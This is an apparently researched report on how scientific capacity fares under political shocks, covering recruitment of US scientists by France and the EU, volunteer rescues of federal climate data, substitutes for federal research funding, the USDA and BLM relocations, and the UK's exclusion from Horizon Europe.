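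Some of those who left had reasons besides Trump's cuts. Alka Patel, an art historian from the University of California, told El País that her decisive moment came in 2024, before the election, when the authorities violently broke up student protests on her campus. The cuts removed any remaining doubts, but her husband is French and she might well have moved without them.

The European Commission launched Choose Europe for Science in May 2025 with about €500 million. It announced the first 16 projects in a pilot scheme on 29 April 2026 (Agence Europe's *‘Choose Europe for Science’ initiative* (2026)). In November it added €210 million to the Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships, which pay researchers to work in other countries (Euronews' *La Commission européenne ajoute 210 millions d’euros aux bourses Marie Skłodowska-Curie* (2026)). Applications for EU research funding from people based in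 the United States have more than doubled since Trump's second term began, according to Semafor's *EU looks to poach US scientists amid research funding cuts* (2026). A regional plan in Catalonia aimed to bring in 26 researchers before 2026, but El País found that it had produced no results.

### Will the new arrivals stay?

The French government changed several things after the 2017 programme. Choose France for Science accepts applications all year, so a scientist who loses a grant in October need not wait for the next round. It covers fields from health to artificial intelligence, and its jury can make exceptions for outstanding people in other subjects. It is meant both for researchers who cannot continue their careers where they live and for others France wants to recruit (French Ministry of Higher Education and Research's *The Choose France for Science programme* (2026)).

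The new programmes have not solved the problem of how to keep researchers after their funding ends. The 2017 grants lasted up to five years, but the contracts at Aix-Marseille last three. Choose France for Science is supposed to help researchers win European funding after three years, but they may not get it, and those grants are usually temporary too. Berton says Aix-Marseille will decide later how to keep its recruits.

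Most of those recruits are established professors of about 50, he adds, whereas roughly half of the scientists in the 2017 programme were junior. Established professors can bring money, contacts and students, but they have fewer years left to train people in France. Their reputations may also make it easier for them to find jobs in America and return.

The first contracts will end in 2028 and early 2029, around the end of Trump's term. In 2020 Lauvaux was undecided about his future and thought Joe Biden's election might create opportunities in the United States, but in 2026 he still listed a French laboratory as his affiliation. Parmesan and Schulz had accepted permanent posts before Biden took office. If France wants to keep the new arrivals, it should probably offer them permanent posts before their contracts end, because American universities may be able to compete for them again by then.

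## Can copying save public data from a hostile government?

France could hire climate scientists away from the United States after 2016, but the federal climate records they used stayed on US government servers. Donald Trump had called human-caused climate change a "hoax" and promised to dismantle the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and many researchers and librarians feared that his administration would delete environmental data. Copying the data looked like a good precaution, because most of it was public and could be copied without the government's permission, and a copy costs far less than moving a scientist to France.

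### How volunteers copied the data

Four projects did much of the work, often together. The End of Term Web Archive, a partnership that includes the Library of Congress and the Internet Archive, had saved government websites at the end of each presidential term since 2008. DataRefuge, based at the University of Pennsylvania, organised public events where volunteers downloaded data. The Environmental Data and Governance Initiative (EDGI), a new network of researchers, helped with these events and began to monitor federal websites. Climate Mirror, one of several similar projects (Sare, 2017), copied climate datasets to servers outside the government.

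The people saving government data first had to choose what to copy. The public nominated 11,382 web pages for the End of Term archive, according to *Spotlight on Digital Government Information Preservation*, a review of DataRefuge by the librarians Johnson and Kubas. A crawler, a program that saves a page and then follows its links to others, could copy most ordinary pages. EDGI's *Archiving Data* reports that volunteers used a browser extension to send 63,076 pages to the Internet Archive.

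Crawlers cannot copy most databases. If a visitor has to choose a county and a year before a page displays any figures, the crawler saves only the empty form. To copy the figures, someone has to work out how the form queries the database and write a program that requests every county and year in turn. EDGI counted 21,798 pages with datasets, about a third of the pages it had sent.

A copy is also of little use if nobody can show that it is faithful. Volunteers therefore had to record where each file came from, who copied it and how, which DataRefuge called the "cornerstone" of the project. A checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents, changes if anyone alters the file. Researchers can use it years later to confirm that a file is the one the volunteers saved, but not that the volunteers saved the right file.

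Someone then had to describe each dataset, because a column of numbers is useless to a reader who doesn't know the units or where the instruments were. The files also had to be stored in several places. Libraries already had a model for this in LOCKSS ("lots of copies keep stuff safe"), a network in which 36 institutions each keep copies of the same government documents.

The Internet Archive reported that it saved over 200 terabytes between autumn 2016 and spring 2017, about half of it websites and half data from federal file servers. But storage wears out. UC3's *The Datamirror.org Experiment* (2018) describes a copy of federal research data that a University of California team put on storage left over from another project. By 2018 that storage had reached the end of its service life.

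### What the first Trump administration removed

On 28 April 2017 the EPA took down most of its climate change information and redirected visitors to a notice that it was updating the site. By the end of Trump's first term the agency had replaced only one of the removed resources, and the replacement left out the climate content, according to EDGI's *Only One EPA Web Resource Has Been Restored*.

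*Visualizing changes to US federal environmental agency websites, 2016–2020* (Nost, Gehrke and colleagues, 2021) measured such changes across the government by comparing saved copies of the same pages from before and during the Trump administration. Across 8,813 pages, the use of "climate change" fell by an estimated 38%. On 2,478 EPA pages, the agency removed 22,023 links between pages, about 24% of the original total. It added 26,368 others, but many of those led to just two pages, one of which was its privacy policy, because the EPA linked to both in the menu at the bottom of every page.

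By 2020, about 500 of these EPA pages, or a fifth, no longer had any links from the rest of the sample. Nost and colleagues describe this as a loss of access to as much as 20% of the EPA's website. The true share is probably lower, because EDGI had picked these pages early in the administration as worth watching, and a page can stay online even when nothing links to it.

Politics does not explain every change. In 2017 the National Park Service removed the climate action plans of 92 parks, which alarmed scientists, but it restored them after making them accessible to disabled readers. The timing of other removals is more suspicious. CleanTechnica's *Shocking Censorship Patterns of Federal Environmental Agency Websites Under Trump* (2021) reports that EDGI found over 80% of the removals it observed came just before or while a regulation was being made. For example, the EPA redirected its whole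 Clean Power Plan site to a single page on "energy independence" more than five months before it proposed to repeal the plan, so people who wanted to object had to find the details elsewhere.

However, the administration does not seem to have deleted large datasets. EDGI's *Changing the Digital Climate*, a review of the administration's first year, found no evidence that it had removed any climate data. Nost and colleagues write that up to 2020 watchdog groups "mostly did not observe outright data destruction".

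The copies of datasets therefore saved little in Trump's first term. Volunteers may have overestimated p, the chance of the shock in the break-even test, or the copying itself may have reduced p, because deleting a dataset achieves little once other people have it. The only evidence of deterrence is an anecdote about monitoring, not copying. An EPA employee told a reporter that nobody was willing to touch the website for fear of news stories about the changes. Copying was cheap enough that it may still have been worthwhile even if p was low.

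The copies of web pages were more useful, because without them nobody could have measured what the administration changed. But this archiving also started late, mostly after the election, so few pages had a saved copy from the first half of 2016. Mainly for that reason, only 9,144 (23%) of the 40,378 addresses on EDGI's list met the study's criteria.

### Did volunteers copy the wrong things?

The events may have favoured data that was easy to copy, whether or not it was at risk. A volunteer can save a web page with one click, while a database needs a programmer, and EDGI counted only about a third of the pages it sent to the Internet Archive as having datasets. The administration mostly removed ordinary web pages and left the databases online, so the pages that were easy to copy were also the ones at risk. This was partly luck, since the organisers had expected to lose data.

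A harder criticism to answer is that volunteers could copy only what the government had already published. The librarian James Jacobs estimated that only about 20% of government information is accessible on the web, according to Free Government Information's *These Advocates Want to Make Sure Our Data Doesn’t Disappear*. An official can suppress an unpublished dataset by not releasing it, and outsiders will have no copy.

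The volunteers were also doing a job that some governments do by law. Since 2004, Iceland has required its web pages to be archived, and Britain extended its legal deposit rules to the web in 2013. American law does not treat removing a web page as destroying a public record. An archiving law would have given the United States regular copies from before 2016 without volunteers, although ordinary crawlers would still have missed the databases.

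### The harder test since 2025

Besides removing web pages, Trump's second administration took interactive tools offline, closed the website of the national climate assessments, and stopped updating a well-known series of disaster statistics.

| Resource | What the government did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| EJScreen, the EPA's map of pollution and poverty | Removed it on 5 February 2025 | Volunteers run a copy |
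| Climate and Economic Justice Screening Tool, a White House map of disadvantaged communities | Removed it early in 2025 | Volunteers restored it within 48 hours |
| Energy Department tool on energy costs for poor households | Removed it early in 2025 | The department put it back on 3 June 2025 |
| National climate assessments | Closed their website on 30 June 2025 | Copies survive in several places |
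| Billion-dollar disasters database | Stopped updating it in May 2025 | A non-profit continues it |
| Climate.gov, a public information site | Dismissed its staff and redirected visitors in 2025 | Former staff opened a replacement in June 2026 |

EJScreen combined pollution measurements with census data on income and race, so residents could compare their neighbourhood with the rest of the state or country. Within a week after EJScreen was removed, Public Environmental Data Partners, a volunteer coalition that includes EDGI, released a reconstruction of the latest version (SEJ, *EPA Removes EJScreen From Its Website (But Not From the Web)*). The coalition's programmers turn rescued data back into maps that people can search and download (Davis 2025, *Green Geeks Liberate Environmental Data*). The coalition also restored the White House tool (EHN, *Scientists restore climate justice data tool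 after Trump administration took it offline*), and it probably helped that the tool's code was public.

The volunteers could not keep up with every removal. EDGI told WBUR (2025) that by August 2025 the government had removed at least 16 tools related to the environment, health and equity. EDGI had collected the data for 13 of them and finished preserving five. By EDGI's count, r in the break-even test was about 0.8 for the data and 0.3 for the tools at that point.

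A copied tool also loses its connections to other tools. Two other EPA tools had used EJScreen's demographic figures, and they lost some of their functions when it disappeared, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Removed EJ Screen from Its Website*. A copy also goes out of date unless someone adds new data. The EPA released the last official version in July 2024, so a person using an unchanged copy in 2028 will see pollution data at least four years old.

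The national climate assessments were easier to save because they are finished reports. NASA first promised to host them, then announced on 14 July 2025 that it had "no legal obligations" to do so (Michigan Public's *The Trump administration reverses its promise to publish key climate reports online* (2025)). By then, the reports were available from the library of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and from the Internet Archive. Copying saved all five reports, the latest from 2023, but it cannot produce new ones. Congress requires a sixth assessment, but nobody was working on one in July 2025, according to RealClimate's *National Climate Assessment links* (2025).

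### Why the courts did not restore the tools

In April 2025 the Sierra Club and three other groups sued the government to get the tools back. The lawsuit may have helped with one of them. The Energy Department reposted its tool and told the groups that it did not expect to remove it again, and they dropped that tool from the suit, according to the Climate Litigation Database. Farmers had also sued successfully to restore other climate resources they relied on, according to *Trump deletes national climate assessment website*, a repost of an item from The Verge.

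But on 11 March 2026 a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed what remained of *Sierra Club v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026). He held that no law had required the agencies to publish the tools, so the groups had no right to them. He added that even if they had such a right, they had not suffered the injury needed to sue, because they could still get the underlying data from other public sources.

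The groups had replied that they needed more than the raw data. Without the tools, they had to find each dataset, clean it and write programs to repeat the analysis. They also said that courts and regulators accepted figures from an official tool, but that their own figures might need an expert witness to defend them. Courts and regulators may also be less willing to accept figures from an exact copy of EJScreen on a volunteer's server.

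After this ruling, a successful rescue could make it harder to force the government to restore the original data, because information that is available elsewhere may not support a lawsuit. The court did not decide this question, since the judge discussed the public datasets behind the tools and not the volunteers' copies. The risk is also a poor reason to stop copying, because a lawsuit can fail anyway, and this one took eleven months.

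### Keeping a website or a record going

A website needs people to write and check new material. Climate.gov explained NOAA's climate science to the public and had more than 15 million visits in 2024. It was one of the few executive-branch sites studied by Nost and colleagues that increased their use of "climate change" during Trump's first term. In 2025 the administration dismissed its staff.

After the government shut down Climate.gov, its former programme manager, Rebecca Lindsey, and several colleagues rebuilt it as Climate.us. By 1 July 2026 they had raised about $380,000 from the public, received a large anonymous donation and recruited 80 scientists as unpaid fact-checkers (Los Angeles Times' *After Trump axed federal employees running climate site, thousands crowdfund its comeback* (2026)). Downloading the old articles was fairly simple, but replacing the software was harder. The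 government site's search function, for example, was too expensive to keep using, according to Michigan Public's *Ex-NOAA employees re-create a valuable climate data site shut down by Trump* (2026). The site had full service again a year after the closure, but its money may last only until February 2027.

The billion-dollar disasters database is the best example of a data series that survived. It records the cost of every storm, drought, wildfire or other weather disaster that has done at least $1 billion of damage in the United States since 1980, after adjusting for inflation. NOAA kept the old figures online but decided not to add disasters from after 2024. Adam Smith, who had led the work at NOAA, told Bloomberg that he left in April 2025 after facing pressure to stop it (Carrier Management (2025)). The non-profit Climate Central hired him and relaunched the database that October.

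The new series follows directly from the old one. NOAA had counted 403 disasters up to the end of 2024, according to Senator Welch's office. Climate Central's *Mid-2026 Update* (2026) adds 23 for 2025 and 12 for the first half of 2026, and gives a total of

403 + 23 + 12 = 438

Climate Central uses the same published method as NOAA. Smith's move probably mattered too, because applying the method requires judging which of more than a dozen sources to trust for each storm. Climate.us also hired people who had run the original. This fits Collins's finding that written instructions are rarely enough.

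Most climate records would be harder to continue. Smith could count the disasters of early 2025 afterwards because insurers and agencies still had records of the damage, but a missed measurement of the air temperature above Kansas last May can't be made later. A temperature record also needs staff to maintain the instruments and test each new one against the one it replaces, because otherwise a change of thermometer can look like a change in the climate. NOAA lost more than a fifth of its workforce in the first months of Trump's second term, and staff shortages disrupted weather balloon launches at several offices, according to My Modern Met's *Scientists Relaunch Climate.gov a Year After the Trump Administration Shut It Down*. Copying existing data can't fill the gaps this leaves. Johnson and Kubas had warned after the 2017 events that, in the worst case, the government might stop collecting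 data altogether.

Even the disasters database still depends on government data. Climate Central's *U.S. Billion-Dollar Weather and Climate Disasters* lists federal disaster aid, crop insurance payments, flood insurance claims and NOAA's own storm records among its sources. If the agencies stopped publishing these, Smith would have to rely much more on private insurers, who know little about uninsured losses.

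## Can states, universities and donors replace federal research?

Climate Central could afford to continue the disasters database, but observing the climate costs far more than compiling damage figures. For fiscal 2018, which began in October 2017, Congress gave NOAA $5.9 billion and NASA's Earth science division $1.9 billion. States, universities and donors stepped in during Trump's first term, but most federal climate research survived because Congress refused to cut it.

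### Four years of rejected cuts

The first Trump administration asked Congress every year to cut the budget of NOAA's research arm, the Office of Oceanic and Atmospheric Research, by between 32% and 41%. Congress increased it every year. The table also shows the office's Climate Research programme.

| Fiscal year | NOAA research office, requested | NOAA research office, enacted | Climate Research, enacted | NASA Earth science, enacted |
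|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about $350m | $549m | $158m | $1,921m |
| 2019 | $322m | $566m | $159m | $1,931m |
| 2020 | $335m | $590m | $170m | $1,972m |
| 2021 | $353m | $614m | $182m | $2,000m |

The NASA figures are from the Congressional Research Service's *NASA Appropriations and Authorizations* (2021). Most of the NOAA figures are from budget reports by the American Institute of Physics (AIP), and the last Climate Research figure is from the American Geophysical Union (2020). The first request is an estimate based on the 32% cut that AIP reported.

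Over the four years, Congress gave the office about $2.32 billion, although the administration had asked for about $1.36 billion. States and donors would otherwise have had to provide the $960 million difference for this office alone.

The money was less safe than these totals suggest, because in the first two years the House of Representatives also wanted deep cuts to Climate Research. For 2019 the House accepted the administration's plan to cut the programme by 38% and end its $48 million of competitive grants, and the plan failed only because the Senate refused it (AIP). The Democrats then won the House. When the administration proposed similar cuts for 2020, the new chair of the House subcommittee for NOAA called the proposed budget "wildly unrealistic and unworkable" (AIP). By 2021 the competitive grants had grown to $64 million (Schwarber 2021, *Final FY21 Appropriations*).

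The administration also tried to cancel five NASA Earth science missions. Congress ordered NASA to fund four of them, and NASA had already cancelled the fifth because its costs had grown. Dreier (2018), writing for the Planetary Society, a space science advocacy group, was surprised that the Earth science division kept its budget, because Trump's campaign had wanted to remove it from NASA.

A research budget can hold steady and still pay for less research. NASA's Earth science budget grew by less than 5% between 2017 and 2021, so after inflation it probably paid for slightly less. At NOAA, much of the increase for 2018 went to weather research, while Climate Research stayed at $158 million (Wolfe (2018), in *Final FY18 Appropriations*). The EPA's science account was mostly flat that year, according to AIP. But none of these programmes came close to losing a third of its money.

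### What the substitutes did

The administration could dismiss its scientific advisers without Congress's approval, but outsiders could help the advisers continue their work. After it dismissed the committee that advised on the national climate assessments, the members continued with support from New York State and Columbia University. A panel that had reviewed air pollution research for the EPA also met again on its own after the agency dismissed it.

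Dismissed advisory panels are fairly easy to restart. Their capacity is mostly their members' expertise, and they need little more than travel money, some staff and other people's published research. They cannot restore their legal standing, and an agency that has dismissed a panel is free to ignore its later recommendations. The advice is still useful to states, courts and any later administration that wants it.

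California planned a replacement instrument, a state satellite that would find leaks of methane, a powerful greenhouse gas. The plan led to the non-profit Carbon Mapper and a launch in 2024, more than three years after the first Trump administration left office. Satellites take years to build, so one begun after a political shock cannot measure what happens before it launches. Carbon Mapper adds a useful new kind of measurement, but a satellite that looks for methane leaks cannot replace one that measures sea temperature.

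Two of the best-known responses to Trump's climate policy did not replace federal research. The governors in the US Climate Alliance replaced some federal policy by promising to keep working towards the goals of the Paris agreement. Michael Bloomberg, the businessman and former mayor of New York, gave money to the UN climate secretariat to make up for missing American contributions. This helped keep the secretariat running, but it supports negotiations and does not operate satellites or laboratories.

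### What the rest would cost

The federal budget shows why outsiders took over some functions and left others alone.

| Federal item | Cost in one year |
|---|---|
| NOAA's contribution to the national climate assessment, 2020 | At least $3m |
| NOAA's competitive climate grants, 2021 | $64m |
| NOAA's climate laboratories and university institutes, 2021 | $76m |
| One aircraft for flying into hurricanes, 2018 | $121m |
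| NOAA's main weather satellites, 2018 | $1.7bn |
| NASA Earth science, 2021 | $2.0bn |

The former NOAA staff who rebuilt Climate.gov raised about $380,000 from the public. That would have funded NOAA's competitive grants for about two days, or its satellites for about two hours. Even governments have spent little by comparison. France and Germany planned to spend about €75 million over up to five years on the climate scientists they recruited after 2017. Over the full five years, that is €15 million a year, roughly a quarter of what NOAA spent on competitive grants alone.

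Synthesis, or assessing what existing studies show, is cheap because someone else has already paid for the studies. The administration wanted to stop funding the climate assessment as a separate item, but Congress refused (Schwarber 2020, *Final FY20 Appropriations*). If Congress had agreed, a state or a foundation could easily have replaced the $3 million.

Weather satellites are harder to replace, even for a very rich donor, because someone has to keep paying for the next one. In 2018 Congress gave NOAA $419 million for future polar satellites, to keep launches in fiscal 2026 and 2031 on schedule. The administration had first asked to cut this programme by 45%, then changed its mind. A donor taking it over would have had to commit hundreds of millions of dollars a year for more than a decade, whereas Central European University could not count on its only donor to fund even one new building.

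Long observation series also need steady funding. New money can restart a committee after a break, but a temperature record needs funding before measurements stop, because missed readings cannot be taken later.

Universities employ many of the scientists who could do this work, but they depend on the same federal money. NOAA runs much of its research through cooperative institutes, which are partnerships with universities, and its competitive grants go largely to outside researchers. According to AIP, the administration acknowledged in its 2019 budget request that ending those grants would reduce support for universities and the institutes. A university can keep a laboratory open for a year or so while it looks for new money, but it can hardly replace its main funder when that funding ends.

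### Moving an agency and losing its staff

Congress protected research budgets much better than it protected research teams. In August 2018 the Department of Agriculture announced it would move two of its research agencies out of Washington. The Economic Research Service (ERS) mostly employs economists, who study food, farming and rural life. The National Institute of Food and Agriculture (NIFA) awards research grants, about $2 billion a year by 2021. The department notified Congress but took the view that the Secretary of Agriculture already had the authority to move them.

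In June 2019 the department chose Kansas City, and staff had about four months to decide whether to move. According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, the department said that the agencies would recruit better people there, be closer to farmers and save taxpayers more than $300 million over 15 years. GAO later found that the savings estimate left out the cost of losing staff, training new ones and getting less work done. The department had also ruled out the region that scored highest for closeness to farming, because of its cost of living, according to Government Executive (2022). The department never claimed that the agencies' research was poor, so the move counts as a political shock even if saving money was the real motive.

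GAO's *Agency Relocations* (2022) shows what happened to the staff.

| Permanent full-time staff | ERS | NIFA |
|---|---|---|
| September 2018 | 273 | 288 |
| July 2020 | About 150 | About 150 |
| June 2022 | 285 | 323 |
| Share with two years' service or less, September 2018 | 16% | 18% |
| Share with two years' service or less, September 2021 | 66% | 79% |

Government Executive (2023) reported that the number of journal articles and research reports from the ERS fell by half between fiscal 2018 and 2020, roughly in line with the fall in staff. The law requires the agency's regular market outlook reports and managers gave them priority, so those did not decline and the whole loss was in original research.

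NIFA's typical time to process and fund a competitive grant rose from 205 to 235 days. By the end of March 2020, the agency had funded only 53% of the competitive grants from the previous year's proposals, the lowest share since 2015. The move therefore also delayed money for university scientists who had never worked in Washington.

Both agencies then recovered surprisingly fast. By 2021 the ERS was publishing about as many research reports as before the move, and NIFA was processing grants faster than in any of the previous five years. German science departments took decades to recover from the dismissals of 1933, but the American agencies still had their budgets, could advertise every vacant post, and depended less on a few outstanding people.

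They also recovered partly by giving up on the purpose of the move. During the pandemic the department let staff work from home, and in November 2021 it began letting some new recruits live elsewhere permanently. NIFA hired 71 people into permanently remote jobs between August 2021 and May 2022, and its officials thought this had attracted more candidates.

The agencies also lost knowledge, which staff numbers and output do not measure. Laura Dodson, an ERS economist and union officer, said in KCUR's *These research agencies still haven't recovered after they were forced to move* (2021) that they had lost "hundreds, if not thousands of staff years of expertise". A union has reason to stress the damage, but her estimate is plausible, because about 278 people left in fiscal 2019 alone, and an average of only four years' service each would total more than 1,100 years. The share of Black employees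 among NIFA's permanent staff also fell, from 47% before the move to 19% two years after it.

Central European University, which began moving to Vienna the same autumn, says it lost no faculty, but it had planned for longer and let staff commute at first. How much capacity survives a relocation seems to depend heavily on whether the organisers are trying to preserve the team.

### Vacancies at the Bureau of Land Management

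In July 2019 the Department of the Interior announced that it would also move the headquarters of its Bureau of Land Management from Washington to Grand Junction, Colorado, and other western offices. The bureau manages public land and is not mainly a research agency, but its records show how hard it is to measure the damage from a move.

According to GAO's *Bureau of Land Management*, only 41 of the 176 people who had to relocate (23%) accepted. In January 2020 the bureau had counted 90 acceptances out of 179 (GAO). The most likely explanation is that many people first agreed to move and then found other jobs.

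Vacant posts at the Bureau of Land Management's headquarters rose from 121 in July 2019 to 326 in March 2020, then fell to 142 by May 2021. Casey Hammond, a senior Interior official at the time of the move, said in E&E News' *Black, Asian employees hit hard by Trump’s BLM HQ move* that vacancies were basically back to where they had started. But the bureau had also eliminated some headquarters posts and transferred others to its state offices, so those posts could no longer count as headquarters vacancies. The permanent headquarters staff was 18% smaller in January 2021 than when the move was announced.

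Critics can also overstate the damage from the move. Between 2016 and 2021, headquarters lost 34% of its staff with at least 25 years' service in the department, while the state offices, which did not move, lost 29% of theirs. The difference is only five percentage points, and ordinary retirements and hiring restrictions probably explain most of the rest of the headquarters loss. The comparison may understate the move's effect, because the bureau filled gaps at headquarters by promoting people from the state offices, which would have reduced the loss at headquarters and increased it in the state offices.

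In September 2021 the Biden administration announced that the headquarters would return to Washington. Several of the managers GAO interviewed said that experienced people had left too quickly to pass on what they knew, and moving the office back could not restore that knowledge.

### Stronger pressure since 2025

The second Trump administration proposed much deeper cuts than the first. An April 2025 budget document would have abolished NOAA's research office as a separate division and cut most of its budget, leaving about $171 million, according to Axios' *Trump eyes huge climate research cuts at NOAA* (2025). This is 72% less than Congress gave the office for 2021, while the deepest cut the first administration proposed was 41%. The plan would have ended all funding for NOAA's university institutes and its climate, weather and ocean laboratories, including the Global Monitoring Laboratory,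 which keeps long records of the atmosphere.

Congress continued to resist the cuts, though perhaps less firmly. It kept NASA's science budget for 2025 at the previous year's $7.3 billion, according to a later edition of the Congressional Research Service's fact sheet. For 2027, the House proposed much smaller cuts to several science agencies than the administration wanted, AIP reports. As of late 2026, Congress still had to make the final spending decisions when it returned after the November elections (AIP).

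Congress's refusal to cut budgets protected less research than in Trump's first term, because the administration did more of the damage without changing budgets. NOAA lost over a fifth of its staff within months of Trump's return, before Congress had voted on any of his new budgets. AIP describes approved grants that then faced further reviews and delays. In the first term, money that Congress appropriated for climate research mostly reached scientists, but it now does so less reliably. Substitutes have again worked best on small jobs, such as reviving websites and the disasters database, and are no better able to replace a large laboratory than they were in 2017.

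Staff losses may also be harder to measure this time. GAO had advised the Bureau of Land Management to track its vacancies and plan its future workforce, and the bureau had a plan by January 2025. According to GAO, by May 2026 the bureau had paused that plan and was not tracking vacancies itself, because the Interior Department had taken over its personnel work.

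## What does a country lose outside a shared research programme?

The UK was outside Horizon Europe, the European Union's research programme, from 2021 to 2023. The British government promised to pay its scientists what they would have received from the programme. Unlike the American states and donors that lacked the money to replace federal research, it could afford to do this, but the scientists still lost partners, leading roles and some colleagues.

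### What association gives

Horizon Europe runs from 2021 to 2027 with a budget of about €95 billion. It has three parts, called pillars. Pillar one mostly supports individual scientists. It includes the European Research Council (ERC), which gives large grants to single investigators in any subject, and the Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships. Pillar two pays for collaborative projects on subjects such as health and climate. Universities, companies and institutes from several countries apply for these projects together, as a consortium. Pillar three supports innovation, especially in small companies.

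A country outside the EU can join through association. It pays into the budget, and its researchers then compete on nearly the same terms as those in member states. Researchers from rich countries that are not associated can usually join a consortium only if they cover their own costs. Associated countries still face some limits. For example, British companies cannot get investment from pillar three's equity fund, according to UKRO's *UK Participation in EU Programmes for Research, Innovation, Earth Observation* (2025).

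### How Northern Ireland kept the UK out

The UK–EU trade deal of late 2020 promised the UK association with Horizon Europe, but the association agreement was left unsigned. *Delay joining the €95bn Horizon Europe programme puts UK science in limbo* (Allen) reports that association then became a bargaining chip in the dispute over Northern Ireland. The Brexit settlement had kept Northern Ireland under many EU rules on goods, which meant checks on goods arriving from the rest of the UK. The British government wanted to change this, and the EU blocked association while the dispute continued. Neither side objected to British science, whereas Western institutions deliberately cut their ties with Russia in 2022.

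The Windsor Framework, a new agreement on Northern Ireland, ended the dispute in early 2023. Negotiators then spent months on how much the UK should pay, since it had missed more than two years of the seven-year programme (Physics World, *Delight as UK strikes deal to join the EU’s flagship Horizon Europe*). They announced a deal that September, and the UK became an associated country on 1 January 2024.

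### Brussels judged, London paid

The British government had promised in November 2021 to fund any British researcher who won a Horizon Europe grant, and it repeatedly extended this guarantee. The national funding agency, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), explains the procedure in *UK association to Horizon Europe and the UK Horizon Europe guarantee* (2023). A British university applied to the European Commission as a "beneficiary", a partner that receives EU money. The Commission had the proposal assessed alongside all the others. If the proposal won, the university changed its status to "associated partner", which let it take part without EU money, and sent the details to UKRI. UKRI then paid for the British part of the work for the lifetime of the grant.

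This meant UKRI did not have to build its own system of international review, and British scientists could keep competing with scientists in the rest of Europe. But it worked only because the Commission still accepted British applications.

Budget figures often combine the guarantee with other payments for EU programmes, but its cost can be estimated roughly. In 2024, the first year back, British researchers won €994 million according to EdCentral, which cites the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). That was 9.3% of the funding the department counted. The UK's share in 2023 was 5.8%, so if the total was the same in both years, British winners in 2023 were due about

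€994 million × 5.8 / 9.3 ≈ €620 million

Three such years would cost about €1.9 billion. The government is still paying because grants last several years. In its 2025–26 budget, DSIT increased funding for the guarantee by £75 million.

### What the money could not replace

During these three years, British institutions could not lead a consortium or count towards the minimum of three EU or associated countries that a collaborative project generally needs. A French and a German laboratory that invited a British one therefore still had to find a partner in a third eligible country, which made the British laboratory a less attractive partner.

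Carsten Welsch, a physicist at the University of Liverpool, won €2.6 million to lead a network for training doctoral students. A few weeks later the EU told him that British institutions could no longer lead projects or receive such funding. Liverpool handed the coordination to an Italian institute, and Welsch could no longer recruit and supervise the network's fellows in other countries. Karen Kirkby, who leads research on proton therapy in Manchester, also had to hand over projects she had organised. She could not carry on with a British team alone, because the cancers she studies are so rare that no single country has enough patients for a trial.

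British universities could not hold ERC grants either. The ERC warned winners that they would lose their grants unless the UK associated by 29 June 2022 or they moved to an eligible country. Allen reports that 19 of the 134 winners, about 14%, moved and that the ERC was terminating the other 115 grants. Those who stayed could take money from UKRI's guarantee instead. Without it, many more of this first group would probably have left.

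The replacement grants were still not quite the same as ERC grants. Scientists could describe their project as "selected by the ERC, funded by UKRI" and use the ERC's logo. But UKRI says they cannot apply for the ERC's follow-up Proof of Concept grants, even now that the UK is associated, because those are only for scientists whose original grant came from the Commission.

Collaborative projects suffered more because a British researcher needed foreign partners to accept the risk too. In Universities UK's *Realising our potential* (2026), member universities describe established partners who did not want to include them in an application. Including a British university would not have cost these partners any money, since the British government was paying for it, but they could not be sure how long the arrangement would last.

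### How much of the decline began with the referendum?

Britain's decline in the EU programmes began well before its exclusion. The UK took part fully in the previous programme, Horizon 2020 (2014 to 2020), and its institutions could lead projects and received EU money until the end. Even so, their share of all participations in proposals fell from 12% in 2014 to 6% in 2020, according to DSIT's *Evaluation of UK participation in H2020* (2025), a study by the consultancy Technopolis. The UK dropped from first place among participating countries to fifth.

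The 2016 vote to leave the EU explains much of this. In the study's survey of successful British applicants, 55% said the vote had significantly reduced their ability to coordinate applications, and 47% found it harder to join consortia. Many foreign partners feared that reviewers would mark down a proposal with a British member, but Technopolis found no sign that they did. Proposals with British partners had a 13.5% chance of success, compared with 11.1% for others. This suggests the fear was misplaced, though it does not prove that adding a British team improved a proposal, because partners may have become choosier about which British teams they invited.

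Universities also closed some of the offices that had helped researchers apply for EU funding, and young scientists never learned how it worked. These losses would have continued even if the UK had joined Horizon Europe on time.

To estimate what exclusion added, it helps to look at what happened when it ended. DSIT's *Statistics on UK Participation in EU Framework Programmes, 2014-2024* shows the UK's share of funding in the last year outside and the first year back:

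| Part of the programme | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Pillar one, mainly individual grants | 11.0% | 14.3% |
| Pillar two, collaborative projects | 3.7% | 6.2% |
| Pillar three, innovation | 5.4% | 5.1% |
| Whole programme | 5.8% | 9.3% |

Association returned the UK to roughly its 2018 or 2019 level, but not to its earlier peak. The 3.5 points it regained in 2024 are a rough estimate of what it had lost through exclusion, and the remaining gap mostly reflects damage done earlier. That estimate may be too low, because a new consortium takes years to build. It is also imprecise, because DSIT had to count successful proposals instead of signed grants for 2021 to 2023, and it warns that the two are not directly comparable.

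Universities UK reports a larger rise in pillar one, from 8% to 14%. It used UKRI's data for the years outside the programme, which probably explains why its starting figure is lower than DSIT's 11.0%. Both sources show a clear recovery.

Norway's experience suggests that a country can do well in the EU's research programmes without being an EU member. Norway was associated with the programmes throughout, and its share of the funding rose from 2.22% at the end of Horizon 2020 to about 3% in Horizon Europe. Association alone may not explain the rise, because Norway also gives its applicants unusually strong support, including money for writing proposals.

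### Did British science produce less?

British researchers won much less EU money, but it is harder to show that British science as a whole suffered. Technopolis compared the UK's publications with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other countries chosen to resemble the UK before the referendum. Lower participation in Horizon 2020 had no significant effect on the number of British papers except in biochemistry, chemistry, and earth and planetary sciences. Technopolis calls the results inconclusive, and they cover only the years when UK participation was declining, before the UK was excluded.

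A small effect would be plausible. Horizon 2020 paid British participants €7.8 billion over seven years, a modest part of what a large scientific country spends on research. Some researchers also found other ways to continue. Of the unsuccessful British applicants surveyed, 54% had abandoned their idea, so up to 46% may have gone ahead in some form. Of the successful applicants, 73% believed they would have had to abandon theirs without the grant. They may have overestimated how much they needed it, though their projects may also have been larger than those of the unsuccessful applicants.

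Any loss may have been in quality. British papers funded by Horizon 2020 were cited more than other papers by the same researchers, perhaps because a large international team can do work its members could not do separately. But the programme also selects the best proposals, and a researcher's best idea would probably be cited more whoever funded it.

### Why individual grants recovered first

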